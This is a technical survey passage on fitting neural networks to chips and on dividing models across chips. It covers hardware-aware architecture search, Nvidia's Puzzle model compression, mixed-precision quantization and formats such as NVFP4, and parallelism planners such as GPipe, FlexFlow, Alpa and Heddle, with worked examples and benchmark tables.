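The most reliable safeguard is to measure the best candidates on hardware, as Google does with tile sizes. This works well for a kernel that runs in microseconds, but it is slower for layouts because each test requires compiling and running the whole network. For a chip that doesn't exist yet, the final check has to be a slower simulator or RTL, either of which may have errors too.

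## Fitting the neural network and its number formats to the chip

The searches described so far keep the neural network fixed. Its designers can also change the network to suit the chip, by choosing different layers or by storing its numbers with fewer bits (quantization). These changes can alter the network's answers, so the search has to measure accuracy as well as speed.

### Scoring accuracy and speed together

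In hardware-aware neural architecture search, a program proposes a network, trains it briefly, and measures its latency on the target chip. It then combines the two results into one score. Google's searches use this one:

**score = accuracy × (latency / target)^w**

The exponent w is a small negative number, so at the same accuracy a slower network scores lower. Suppose the target is 10 milliseconds. Network A is 77.0% accurate and takes 10 milliseconds, and network B is 79.5% accurate and takes 15. Network A scores 77.0 whatever w is. With w = −0.07, network B scores 77.3 and wins, but with w = −0.09 it scores 76.7 and loses.

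Google had used a latency exponent of −0.07 to score networks for phones. In *Searching for Fast Model Families on Datacenter Accelerators*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2021) changed it to −0.09 for TPUs and GPUs, where they found accuracy less sensitive to latency. With that exponent, a network with twice the latency of another must be about 6% more accurate, in relative terms, to get the same score.

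*Rethinking Co-design of Neural Architectures and Hardware Accelerators* (Zhou, Dong and colleagues, 2021) also uses a stricter version, which sets w to 0 for networks that meet the target and to −1 for those that miss it. Network B would then score only 53.

### Why counting operations misleads

Many architecture searches have minimised the number of arithmetic operations instead of measuring latency. EfficientNet, which ran so poorly on the TPU v3, needs few operations because of its depthwise convolutions. Li and colleagues searched for a faster replacement, EfficientNet-X, and used the roofline to explain why operation counts had been a poor guide:

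**latency = operations / (speed allowed by the roofline × fraction of that speed reached)**

The table compares the smallest network in each family on a TPU v3.

| | EfficientNet-B0 | EfficientNet-X-B0 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image test | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| Multiply-adds per image | 0.39 billion | 0.91 billion |
| Operations per byte | 19.7 | 63.8 |
| Fraction of the roofline reached | 52.4% | 57.3% |
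| Time for 128 images | 13.4 ms | 8.7 ms |

Both networks are memory-bound, so the speed the roofline allows is proportional to operations per byte. The new network does 2.3 times as much arithmetic, but at (63.8 × 57.3%) / (19.7 × 52.4%) = 3.5 times the speed, so it should finish about 1.5 times as fast. This matches the measurements.

The main change lets the search merge a depthwise convolution with the layer next to it to form a standard convolution. Zhang and colleagues, who built FAST, report that this option sped up EfficientNet-B7 on the TPU v3 by 43%. Li and colleagues measured a 57% speedup for the whole redesign, with the time for 128 images falling from 621 to 396 milliseconds. The redesign also added a layer that reshapes the image data to give later layers more channels, which fills the chip's arithmetic units better. The larger networks in the family have more layers and take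 smaller images than their EfficientNet counterparts.

The search also chose the activation function, which a network applies to a layer's results. Swish tends to give higher accuracy than the simpler ReLU but takes about four times as many operations. On a TPU, the vector unit runs both activation functions and depthwise convolutions, so the search used ReLU in the parts of the network with depthwise convolutions and swish in most of the others. On Nvidia's V100 GPU, it chose ReLU everywhere, because the GPU's software could fuse only ReLU with the preceding convolution. The search might have chosen a different network if the compiler could also have fused swish.

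When Li and colleagues searched using measured latency but kept EfficientNet's original choice of layers, they found nothing better than EfficientNet-B0 with ReLU. They got a speedup only after engineers who understood the chip added suitable layers for the search to choose from. The resulting family of networks ran on average 56% faster than EfficientNet on the TPU v3 and 91% faster on the V100, at similar accuracy.

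The advantage also carried over to a later chip. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Datacenter ML Accelerators* (Li and Jouppi, 2022) compared the TPU v2 with the TPU v4i, which has up to three times its peak speed. EfficientNet ran 1.3 times as fast on the newer chip, while EfficientNet-X ran 2.6 times as fast. The paper also reports efficiency gains of up to about 40% in Google's internal image projects. The search revealed bottlenecks in existing TPUs that led to changes in later designs. A later section considers whether this mutual influence between networks and chips entrenches today's architectures.

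### Searching the network and the chip together

Zhou and colleagues let the search change the chip as well as the network. They searched over versions of Google's Edge TPU by varying seven settings, including the number of processing elements and the memory in each one. Each setting has four or five options, which gives 50,000 possible chips. One of their network spaces, based on MobileNetV2, contains 8.4 trillion networks, so there are about 4 × 10¹⁷ pairs of chip and network.

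A reinforcement-learning agent proposes a network and a chip together. The program trains each network for five passes over ImageNet, while a cycle-accurate simulator estimates the network's latency on the proposed chip. The score includes a factor that penalises chips larger than the default Edge TPU. The agent needed about 5,000 samples for the MobileNetV2 space. For larger networks, 2,000 samples with 15 passes each gave better results.

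The table compares this joint search with a search that could change only the network. The second and third pairs could also use the merged convolutions.

| Size | Search | Accuracy | Latency | Energy per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Network only | 74.6% | 0.38 ms | 0.82 mJ |
| Small | Network and chip | 74.9% | 0.30 ms | 0.75 mJ |
| Medium | Network only | 75.3% | 0.52 ms | 1.32 mJ |
| Medium | Network and chip | 77.9% | 0.51 ms | 1.12 mJ |
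| Large | Network only | 78.2% | 0.74 ms | 1.75 mJ |
| Large | Network and chip | 79.5% | 0.72 ms | 1.46 mJ |

Zhou and colleagues report that joint search uses as little as half the energy at equal accuracy, but the comparison is with other teams' networks and Google's hand-tuned Edge TPU models. One of Google's models was 77.2% accurate and used 2.72 millijoules. The large network from the network-only search was more accurate and used 36% less energy on the same chip, although it was slower. Much of the reported saving can therefore come from a better network. In the table, searching over the chip design as well saved 9% to 17% of the energy. It also raised accuracy, so the saving at equal accuracy would be somewhat larger.

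For small networks, the search chose chips with more processing elements and less memory than the default. For large networks, it chose more memory. This is partly why searching in stages did much worse with the same number of samples. The staged search first optimised the chip for a standard network, then optimised the network for that chip. Doubling the samples helped, but the outcome still depended heavily on the starting network.

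To avoid training every candidate separately, the team also tried a single large network in which all the candidates share weights. This worked better for small networks but took too many computing resources for large ones. The published version of the work, *Towards the Co-design of Neural Networks and Accelerators* (2022), adds tests on real Edge TPUs, including the one in Google's Pixel 6 phone. Networks that label every pixel of an image ran 30% faster there than the best earlier ones of equal accuracy. The results for redesigned chips still come only from the simulator.

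### Rebuilding a trained language model

Nvidia's *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) starts from one trained language model and replaces parts of it, because training thousands of candidates, even briefly, would be far too expensive. The paper applies this method to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The search has six options for the attention part, such as sharing keys and values among more heads or removing attention entirely, and nine for the feed-forward part, mostly narrower versions. That makes 54 combinations per layer and about 10¹³⁸ possible models.

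The search works as follows:

1. Train each replacement part separately to reproduce the output of the original part. This takes at most (6 + 9) × 80 = 1,200 small training jobs, compared with 4,320 for every combination.
2. Measure each part's running time and memory use on the target GPU.
3. Put one replacement at a time into the original model and measure how much the model's predictions change.
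4. Use a solver to pick one combination for each layer, so that the sum of these changes is as small as possible and the model meets its limits on memory, latency and throughput.
5. Train the assembled model to reproduce the original's predictions, a process called distillation.

The memory limit in step 4 depends on the number of conversations the GPU serves at once:

**weights + batch size × KV cache per conversation ≤ GPU memory**

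A larger batch makes better use of the arithmetic units but leaves less memory for weights, so the solver runs once for each batch size. Each run takes seconds. The whole process used fewer than 50 billion training tokens, compared with more than 15 trillion for the original model.

The result, Nemotron-51B, kept 98.4% of the original's average benchmark score and produced 1.8 to 2.2 times as many tokens per second on each H100 GPU. The search kept layers 16 to 42 at full size and cut many of the others. Having a variety of parts to choose from helped. Before the final training, the model from the full search scored 78.4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 75.4 when Bercovich and colleagues allowed the search only to delete parts. Accuracy fell on texts longer than 64,000 tokens, but extra training on long texts brought a sister model to 95% of its parent's score at 128,000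 tokens.

Nvidia has since applied Puzzle to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues, 2026) shrinks OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B to 88 billion parameters. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues, 2026) shrinks Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, which combines attention with Mamba layers. Mamba layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache.

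| Original | Result | What the search changed | Training tokens | Throughput | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51B | Attention, feed-forward width | 45 billion | 1.8–2.2× | 98.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88B | Number of experts, attention span | 84 billion | 1.2–1.6× | 101–108% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 121B | 75B | Expert width, experts per token | 120 billion in the search, more later | About 2× | 98.3% |

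For gpt-oss, the search had to meet two speed targets at once, and different changes helped with each. With 64,000 tokens of input and 64,000 of output, the KV cache was the bottleneck. The search limited 8 of the 18 full-attention layers to the most recent 8,192 tokens, which made the cache 40% smaller. With 4,000 tokens of input and 4,000 of output, most of the speedup came from removing a quarter of the experts. On a single H100, the original model often had enough memory for only one long conversation, so the freed memory allowed larger batches and a 2.8-fold speedup.

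To choose which layers to limit, the team tested each change on a benchmark of reasoning over long documents. The usual measure of prediction changes was unsuitable because most words depend mainly on nearby text, so a layer that finds distant information can appear unimportant.

Tokens per second can also overstate the gain. If a model doubles its speed but writes twice as much before answering, the user waits just as long. The gpt-oss derivative was up to 1.29 times as efficient as the original when measured by completed requests. Its accuracy was above 100% of the original's, but this is weak evidence that a smaller network reasons better, because the derivative received extra reinforcement learning after the search.

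Puzzle's main approximation is in step 4, which adds up the effects of changes that the program tested one at a time. The sum can be inaccurate because two layers may each be dispensable only while the other is present. For Nemotron-3-Super, the team therefore cut the model in three stages, with distillation and new measurements after each one. This raised the average benchmark score only from 68.5 to 69.1, which suggests that the sum was already a good approximation. The cuts varied widely between layers, which kept between 9% and 62% of the expert capacity originally active for each token.

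### Replacing attention in small models

*Jet-Nemotron* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of small language models from Nvidia, also produced by a search that starts with a trained model. The researchers freeze the feed-forward weights and search only over attention, so they don't have to train each candidate from scratch. They first find the layers where full attention matters most, and in the others replace it with linear attention, whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. They then compare existing types of linear attention, design a new one, and tune its dimensions for speed on the GPU. This last step allowed more parameters and better scores at the same generation speed.

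Gu and colleagues report that the 2-billion-parameter model matches or beats Qwen3-1.7B, a full-attention model, on a set of benchmarks and generates text 47 times as fast. The 4-billion-parameter model is 21 times as fast. Both speedups are for long contexts, where the KV cache slows full attention most. Any model with little full attention would be much faster than Qwen3 there, so most of the 47-fold speedup probably comes from limiting full attention and not from the details of the search.

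The choice of objective matters for small language models too, because the model with the fewest parameters isn't necessarily the one with the lowest latency. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) describes hybrid models that Nvidia designed for low latency, and a separate search for the best accuracy per parameter. That search produced a model that scored more than 1.2 percentage points above all the 500-million-parameter baselines on commonsense reasoning.

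### Choosing the number of bits for each layer

Using fewer bits per number saves time and energy, but it introduces rounding errors, which some layers tolerate much better than others. How much a layer gains from fewer bits also depends on whether it is memory-bound or compute-bound. Mixed-precision search therefore chooses the number of bits separately for each layer.

*HAQ* (2018), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses reinforcement learning to choose between 1 and 8 bits. With separate choices for weights and activations (the data that pass between layers), each layer has 64 options, and a 50-layer network has about 10⁹⁰. *Mixed-Precision Training and Compilation for RRAM-based Computing-in-Memory Accelerators* (2026), which applies HAQ to chips that do arithmetic inside their memory, sets out the loop:

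1. The agent reads a description of each layer and picks its bit widths.
2. The program checks whether the network stays within its limits on latency, memory and power.
3. If it doesn't, the program lowers the bit widths one after another until it does.
4. The program trains the quantized network for one pass over the data, and its accuracy determines the reward.
5. The agent learns from a random sample of its past choices and rewards.

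The full training data are used only after the search, for the final version of the network. *Design Automation for Efficient Deep Learning Computing* (2019) reports that HAQ's networks were consistently more accurate than networks with 8 bits in every layer at the same latency. In tests of MobileNet-V1, an image network, on three kinds of hardware, the best bit widths differed from one kind to another.

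HAQ has to retrain the network for every reward, which would be very expensive for a large language model. The alternative is to estimate each layer's sensitivity once and then solve an allocation problem, much as Puzzle does for layers. HAWQ, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced in 2019, estimates sensitivity from the curvature of the loss. A trained network is close to a minimum of its loss, where the slope is almost zero, so the effect of a small rounding error depends mainly on how sharply the loss curves upward:

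**increase in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × (rounding error)²**

A layer in a flat region of the loss can tolerate large errors, so it needs fewer bits than a layer in a steep region. Later versions of HAWQ measure the average curvature of each layer and use an integer-programming solver to allocate bits.

As an example, a made-up network has three layers and 100 million weights. The chip supports 4, 8 and 16 bits, and the weights may use at most 6 bits on average, or 600 million bits in total. The last three columns give the estimated increase in loss, in arbitrary units.

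| Layer | Weights | 4 bits | 8 bits | 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 20 million | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Feed-forward | 60 million | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Output | 20 million | 20 | 2 | 0 |

There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments. Using 8 bits everywhere takes 800 million bits, which is too many. Using 4 bits everywhere takes 400 million and raises the loss by 31. The feed-forward layer has to stay at 4 bits, because at 8 it would take 480 million bits and leave only 120 million for the other two layers, which need at least 160 million. At 4 bits, it leaves 360 million, so the other two layers can both use 8 bits. This assignment takes 560 million bits and raises the loss by only 1 + 3 + 2 = 6.

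Nvidia uses the same method for its own models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes AutoQuantize, which chooses among 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit formats under a limit on the average number of bits. It estimates a layer's sensitivity from the error that quantization causes in the layer's output, weighted by the squared gradient of the loss so that errors with more effect on the loss count for more. The output layer, which turns the model's final state into word probabilities, accounted for nearly half of the total sensitivity to 4-bit numbers, followed by the attention and Mamba layers. The experts, which hold most of the parameters, were fairly robust, so AutoQuantize mostly chose 4-bit formats for them.

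### Block-scaled formats

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. In the usual 4-bit floating-point format, these are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. The chip multiplies these values by a scale factor to cover the range of a layer's weights.

If the whole layer shares one factor, a single large weight can make the small ones imprecise. Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 12. The format's largest value is 6, so the factor has to be 2. The smallest positive weight the format can represent is then 0.5 × 2 = 1, and a weight of 0.3 rounds to zero. Block-scaled formats avoid this by giving each small group of numbers its own factor. In a block whose largest weight is 0.3, the factor can be 0.05, which represents that weight exactly as 6 × 0.05.

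The factors also take up memory, and the formats differ in how many factors they store and how precise those factors are. MXFP8 and MXFP4 belong to an industry standard called Microscaling. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes NVFP4, Nvidia's own format.

| Format | Bits per number | Numbers per block | Scale factor | Average bits with scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP8 | 8 | 32 | 8 bits, powers of two only | 8.25 |
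| MXFP4 | 4 | 32 | 8 bits, powers of two only | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | 4 | 16 | 8-bit floating point, plus one factor for the whole tensor | 4.5 |

The restriction to powers of two can cause large rounding errors at 4 bits. In the block above, MXFP4 would use a factor of 0.0625 instead of 0.05. The weight of 0.3 is 4.8 times that factor, and the nearest available value is 4, so the chip stores 0.25, an error of 17%. NVFP4 can use a factor close to 0.05 and store almost exactly 0.3. Its blocks are also smaller, so each large weight affects fewer neighbours, but it takes up about 6% more memory than MXFP4.

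### How a short list of formats shrinks the search

A datacenter chip runs fast only in the formats its circuits support. With three formats to choose from, a 50-layer network has about 7 × 10²³ possible assignments of formats to layers, compared with about 10⁹⁰ for HAQ's 64 options per layer. Giving operations that run together the same format shrinks the space further. AutoQuantize makes one choice for the projections that produce queries, keys and values, and one for all the experts in a layer. If engineers choose one format for each of six types of layer, only 3⁶ = 729 assignments remain.

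Choosing a number format for each type of layer may work almost as well as choosing one for each individual layer. For the 75-billion-parameter Puzzle model, Bercovich and colleagues took the formats AutoQuantize had mostly chosen for each type in the original model and made them a fixed rule. The rule used slightly fewer bits than AutoQuantize's assignment, and accuracy was similar. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a recipe that also began with AutoQuantize's results for the smaller Super model: 4 bits for most experts, 8 for Mamba layers and for the experts that every token uses, and 16 for attention. Engineers then tested different average bit widths before choosing the final version. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, however, Nvidia replaced such hand-written rules with the automatic search.

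The best format still depends on the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs have circuits for NVFP4, while the older Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, don't. Bercovich and colleagues therefore made an 8-bit version of the Puzzle model for Hopper and a 4-bit version for Blackwell. They used the 4-bit version on a single H100 only for texts of a million tokens, where memory capacity was the limit and smaller weights helped even without faster arithmetic. The chip also affects the best format for the Mamba layers' stored state. At 16 bits, the state stays accurate only with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. Blackwell does this rounding in hardware, but on Hopper it made 16 bits slower than 32.

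Recent results suggest that quantizing experts to 4 bits reduces accuracy only slightly if the sensitive layers keep more bits. Quantizing the Puzzle model from 16-bit to mostly 4-bit weights lowered no benchmark score by more than 1.3 points, and some scores rose slightly. For Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a model that also handles images and sound, NVFP4 cut the weights from 61.5 to 20.9 GB, with a median accuracy loss of under 1% across 25 benchmarks.

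Training is harder at low precision because many updates are tiny and can round to zero. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports stable training in NVFP4 over 25 trillion tokens, with the final 15% of the network kept at 16 bits for stability. The output projections of the Mamba layers used MXFP8 because too many of their values rounded to zero in NVFP4. In a comparison on the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano, NVFP4 training produced about three times as many zero-valued weight gradients as 16-bit training.

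Precision also changes which network is best. A device with 24 GB of memory can hold 12 billion weights at 16 bits or 48 billion at 4 bits, before counting the cache. In the search described in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), Nvidia first worked out how many parameters would fit, given the planned quantization, text length and number of simultaneous users. The search then cut a 120-billion-parameter model to 74 billion. To fit in 24 GB, those weights can use at most about 2.6 bits each. A search that assumed 16-bit weights would have had to cut the model to 12 billion parameters, about a sixth of that size.

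## Automatic division of a model across many chips

Smaller number formats help a model fit on one chip, but the largest models still need many. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 TB, about seven times the memory of a chip with 288 GB. Training needs far more memory, because the chips also store a gradient for each weight (used to update it) and the optimiser's running averages. A common training recipe uses about 16 bytes per parameter, which would fill 56 such chips, not counting intermediate results. Training on a single chip would also take far too long, even if the model fit.

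Engineers divide the work in four main ways:

| Form of parallelism | What each chip holds | What the chips send |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The whole model and a share of the training examples | Gradients, once per training step |
| Tensor | A slice of each weight matrix | Partial results, within every layer |
| Pipeline | A group of consecutive layers, called a stage | Intermediate results to the next stage, and gradients back |
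| Expert | Some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts layer | Tokens to their chosen experts, and the results back |

In a common variant of data parallelism, each chip stores only a share of the weights and collects the rest just before using them. Engineers can also divide a long text among chips, a method called context parallelism.

Large training runs combine these forms. Tensor parallelism sends a lot of data, so it usually stays among chips with fast links, such as those in one server. Pipeline stages exchange less data and can be further apart. A plan for 512 chips might use tensor groups of 8, chain 8 groups into a pipeline, and run 8 copies of that pipeline on different data. There are 55 ways to choose these three numbers so that their product is 512. There are many more plans if each layer or stage can be divided differently.

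### Idle time in a pipeline

A pipeline stage can't start until the previous one has finished, so if the whole batch of examples moves through together, only one stage works at a time. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) gives the share of time each stage is then idle as 1 − 1/p for p stages, or 87.5% with eight.

*GPipe* (2018) reduces this by cutting the batch into m micro-batches, so that the first stage can begin the second micro-batch while the second stage processes the first. If every stage takes one time step per micro-batch, the last stage waits p − 1 steps for its first input and then works for m steps. Each stage is therefore busy for m of the m + p − 1 steps:

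**idle fraction = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)**

With 8 stages and 32 micro-batches, the idle share of total time is 7/39, or about 18%. *GLM-130B* (2022), which describes training a large bilingual model, reports 8 stages and 176 micro-batches, which gives 7/183, or 3.8%. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) instead divides idle time by useful time, which gives 7/32, or 22%, for the first example.

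More micro-batches can use more memory, because GPipe's schedule keeps intermediate results from all of them until the backward pass, which computes the gradients. Other schedules start each backward pass earlier. A chip can also hold several short, separate groups of layers instead of one long one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the idle fraction for v groups per chip as (p − 1) / (mv + p − 1). Two groups would reduce the 18% to about 10% but would increase traffic between chips.

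### Learning where to put each operation

In *Device Placement Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, Mirhoseini, Pham and colleagues (2017) trained a policy to assign whole operations to devices. The policy is a recurrent neural network that takes each operation's type, output size and connections as input and picks a device for it. The team ran each placement on real hardware for ten training steps and used the average time of the last nine to update the policy. Placements that ran out of memory received a fixed penalty. To keep the problem manageable, the team first merged operations into groups, which reduced the translation network from 22,097 operations to 280 groups.

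They tested a recurrent language model, a translation network and the image network Inception-V3 on a machine with one CPU and two or four GPUs. The baselines included Scotch, a program that divides a graph to balance work and limit communication. The table gives seconds per training step with four GPUs.

| Network | One GPU | Scotch | Expert plan | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 1.57 | 11.52 | 4.46 | 1.57 |
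| Translation | Out of memory | 11.23 | 4.73 | 3.92 |
| Inception-V3 | 4.60 | 23.41 | 10.65 | 3.85 |

The policy put the whole language model on one GPU, and it used a single GPU in three of the six settings. The expert plan for Inception-V3 is a weak baseline because experts normally used a single GPU at that batch size, so the team had to devise a way to split the network.

The translation result is stronger. The learned placement cut a full training run from 230 hours to 166. But finding a placement took 12 to 27 hours, with as many as 160 workers running trials. With 160 workers, even a 12-hour search takes 1,920 machine-hours, 30 times the 64 hours saved in one training run. The policy also had to be retrained from scratch for every new network.

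*Placeto*, by Addanki, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2019), addresses this second problem. Its policy starts with an arbitrary placement and goes through the groups of operations one at a time, choosing a new device for each. A graph neural network describes each group by its cost and its neighbours instead of its position in a list, so the policy can handle other graphs. On unseen networks from the same family as its training data, its placements were nearly as fast as those of a policy trained specifically on each network, while the older recurrent policy did little better than random.

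Placeto also usually needed fewer trials. For Inception-V3 on four GPUs, it needed 5,800, compared with 35,800 for the recurrent method. Translation on four GPUs was an exception. Placeto needed 94,000 trials and the recurrent method needed 51,700, though Placeto's placement ran 16.5% faster.

*GDP* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2019) trained one policy on several kinds of network, including image, language and speech models. The policy places all the operations at once and can handle graphs of more than 50,000 operations. Adapting it to an unseen network took less than a minute, and the results beat the expert placements on all six networks tested. When the team trained a separate policy for each network, the placements were on average 16% faster than the experts'. They were slower only on an eight-layer translation network, by 6%, and only training on several networks together eliminated that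 deficit.

### FlexFlow: simulate, change one operation, repeat

These policies can only move whole operations between devices. FlexFlow, which Jia, Zaharia and Aiken (2018) present in *Beyond Data and Model Parallelism for Deep Neural Networks*, can also split each operation, by training example, by parameter, or by another dimension such as image height. It searches as follows:

1. Measure each type and size of operation once on the hardware and store the time.
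2. Start from a known plan, such as data parallelism, or from a random one.
3. Pick an operation at random and give it a random new split and set of devices.
4. Simulate the new plan from the stored times, counting each transfer as its size divided by the link's bandwidth. Only the affected part of the timeline needs recalculating.
5. Accept or reject the change, then return to step 3 until the time runs out or the search stops improving.

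Like simulated annealing, step 5 sometimes accepts a slower plan:

**probability of accepting = min(1, e^(β × (old time − new time)))**

The search always accepts a faster plan. If β is 0.1 per millisecond, it accepts a plan that is 10 milliseconds slower 37% of the time and one that is 50 milliseconds slower less than 1% of the time.

FlexFlow's simulated times were within 30% of the real ones and ranked the plans for each network correctly. Its plans for Inception-V3 and a translation network ran 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as those reported by Mirhoseini and colleagues on the same type of GPU, and it found them in 14 to 40 seconds on one machine. Jia and colleagues attribute the speedup to the larger space of plans, so the speedup is not evidence that random changes search better than a learned policy. FlexFlow's plans were also up to 2.3 times as fast as expert plans, but its plan for ResNet-101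 differed little from data parallelism.

### Alpa: an integer program inside dynamic programming

*Alpa* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) added pipeline parallelism and divided the problem into two levels. An outer search cuts the network into stages and assigns each stage a group of chips. An inner search decides how to split the operations within each stage, which covers data, tensor and expert parallelism.

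The inner search is an integer program that picks one option per operation to minimise:

**cost = sum of communication within operations + sum of conversions between neighbouring operations**

The estimate leaves out arithmetic time because every option divides the heavy operations evenly. A conversion is needed when, for example, one operation splits its output by rows and the next needs it split by columns. Suppose operation A adds 0 milliseconds if split by rows and 3 if split by columns, operation B adds 5 by rows and 1 by columns, and a conversion adds 5. Choosing the fastest option for each operation separately adds 0 + 1 + 5 = 6 milliseconds, while splitting both by columns adds 3 + 1 = 4.

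The outer search then minimises the time for the whole batch:

**total time = sum of stage times + (m − 1) × slowest stage time**

Four stages of 10 milliseconds and 32 micro-batches take 40 + 31 × 10 = 350 milliseconds. If the stages take 8, 10, 10 and 12 milliseconds instead, the total rises to 412. Dynamic programming, which builds the best plan from the best plans for shorter stretches of the network, finds the division as follows:

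1. Merge the operations into a small number of layers with similar amounts of arithmetic.
2. Run the inner search for every stretch of consecutive layers on every allowed group of chips, estimate its time, and reject it if it doesn't fit in memory.
3. Set a limit on the slowest stage, and find the stages with the lowest total time that stay within it and use all the chips.
4. Repeat step 3 with other limits and keep the fastest plan.

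Zheng and colleagues tested Alpa on up to 64 Nvidia V100 GPUs. For GPT models of up to 39 billion parameters, Alpa matched or slightly beat Megatron-LM, which uses a plan designed by experts. Zheng's team had tuned that plan's three settings by trying combinations. Alpa's plans closely resembled the experts', with equal stages. For mixture-of-experts models, Alpa was 3.5 times as fast as Microsoft's DeepSpeed on two servers and 9.7 times as fast on four. But DeepSpeed's version had no pipeline parallelism, which slowed it severely because the network between servers was slow. No expert plan existed for Wide-ResNet, an image network with very uneven layers. On 16 GPUs, Alpa divided it into three stages with 4, 4 and 8 GPUs.

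Alpa took 40 minutes to plan for the largest GPT model, nearly all of it spent compiling and timing candidate stages. Planning takes longer on larger clusters. *NEST* (2026), which plans for up to 1,024 simulated chips, reports that Alpa was limited to 512, where planning took up to 48 hours and sometimes didn't finish in three days.

### Why structured optimisation took over

The change in the search space was probably the main reason learned placement was displaced. Zheng and colleagues point out that placing whole operations on different devices leaves many of them idle unless micro-batches keep the pipeline full. Once a plan could include splits and pipelines, its running time also became easy to break into parts. An integer program can use the time for each operation and conversion directly, while the early policies had to infer these times from the running time of a complete placement.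 The early policies also worked with two to eight devices, and choosing a device for every operation becomes unwieldy with hundreds. No comparison here gives a learned policy and a solver the same plans to choose from, so there is little direct evidence on the search methods themselves.

In practice, engineers still usually write the plans for dividing a model by hand, according to *AutoParallel* (Wang, Purandare and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta. *AutoParallel* attributes this to automatic planners that need their own runtime software, produce plans that engineers can't easily inspect, and work badly with other optimisations. Hand-tuning also makes economic sense for a flagship model that trains for weeks or months. It works well for a language model made of identical layers, because engineers can use the same division throughout and tune only a few numbers.

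Testing configurations on GPUs can be expensive. Wang and colleagues cite a Hugging Face study that tried 3,306 configurations of LLaMA models on up to 512 GPUs. The study cost about $469,000, and nearly half the configurations ran out of memory.

AutoParallel chooses a split for every operation, much as Alpa's inner search does, and produces an ordinary PyTorch program. On up to 128 H100 GPUs, it matched or beat plans by human experts in most configurations, by at most 18.3%. Replanning matters when the workload changes. For texts of 32,000 tokens, a new plan ran 51% faster than one made for texts of 2,000 tokens. But AutoParallel doesn't choose pipeline stages, and it leaves users to handle the routing of tokens in mixture-of-experts models. The tests therefore don't show that it could plan a frontier training run, which uses far more chips.

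### Clusters with several kinds of chip

Companies keep old GPUs when they buy new ones, as *Tangram* (2026) notes, so a cluster often contains several generations. Equal stages then work badly, because the faster chips have to wait for the slowest. With three GPU types, three tensor-group sizes and eight stages, there are already 9⁸, or about 43 million, ways to choose each stage's GPU type and group size.

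*Heddle* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) returns to reinforcement learning for this problem but gives the policy far fewer decisions. The policy chooses only the number of stages, and the GPU type and tensor-group size for each. Rules based on measured speeds then distribute the layers and set the number of copies, and the program tries a short list of micro-batch sizes and expert layouts. A policy that had to learn every setting needed twice as many trials to reach the same plan.

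Once trained, Heddle planned for clusters of up to 512 GPUs in 0.7 to 8.4 seconds. This speed is valuable because the available GPUs can change while a model is being trained. Heddle's plans had up to 1.85 times the throughput of the best plans from five other planners on ordinary models, and up to 4.6 times on mixture-of-experts models. The mixture-of-experts comparison favors Heddle because none of the other planners could plan expert parallelism. On real hardware, with GPUs joining a job as it ran, Heddle's throughput was 20% to 69% higher than the best baseline's.

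Other planners for mixed clusters still use conventional search. *HAPMoE* (2026) searches six forms of division for mixture-of-experts models and reports up to 3.2 times the throughput of its baselines. *Poseidon* (2026) guarantees a plan that is optimal according to its cost model. Tangram hides the differences between GPUs so that planners built for uniform clusters can handle mixed ones. Aceso, a planner for uniform clusters, produced better plans than Metis, which was designed for mixed ones, even though Aceso ignored the differences between GPUs. Aceso can choose which intermediate results to recompute instead of storing, and this wider choice of plans mattered more than knowledge of the hardware.

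### Choosing the network and the chips as well

The best division also depends on how the chips are connected. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) describes a simulator that searches for the best parallel plan for each network topology (the pattern of links between chips). In a simulated grid of H100-class GPUs, adding wrap-around links or connecting every pair of chips sped up inference but not training. Inference uses small messages, whose delay depends on congestion and the number of links they cross. The time to send the larger messages used in training depends mainly on bandwidth, and the fully connected design had the same total bandwidth per chip as the grid. A topology chosen for training could therefore be a poor choice for inference.

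*ChipLight* (2026) extends the search to the design of chiplets (small chips that share a package) and the optical links between them. Optical switches can reconfigure those links, so one set of cables can support several topologies.

*ArchAgent* (Emani and Manjusha, 2026) uses a language model to choose the chips, the fast links within a group of chips (scale-up) and the network between groups (scale-out). The planner divides a one-megawatt power budget among the groups and can give each one a role. For serving, it might assign prefill to GPUs and decode to chips that keep the weights in on-chip memory. Three specialist agents comment on the design, and an analytical model calculates its speed and identifies the bottleneck. A later section covers a different system also called ArchAgent.

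The score is a weighted average speedup relative to a system of H100 GPUs. Language-model training and serving make up 55% of the weight, and scientific computing makes up the rest.

| Method | Evaluations per run | Runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArchAgent with gpt-oss-120b | 100 | 1 | 1.93 |
| ArchAgent with gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 2 | 1.71 ± 0.16 |
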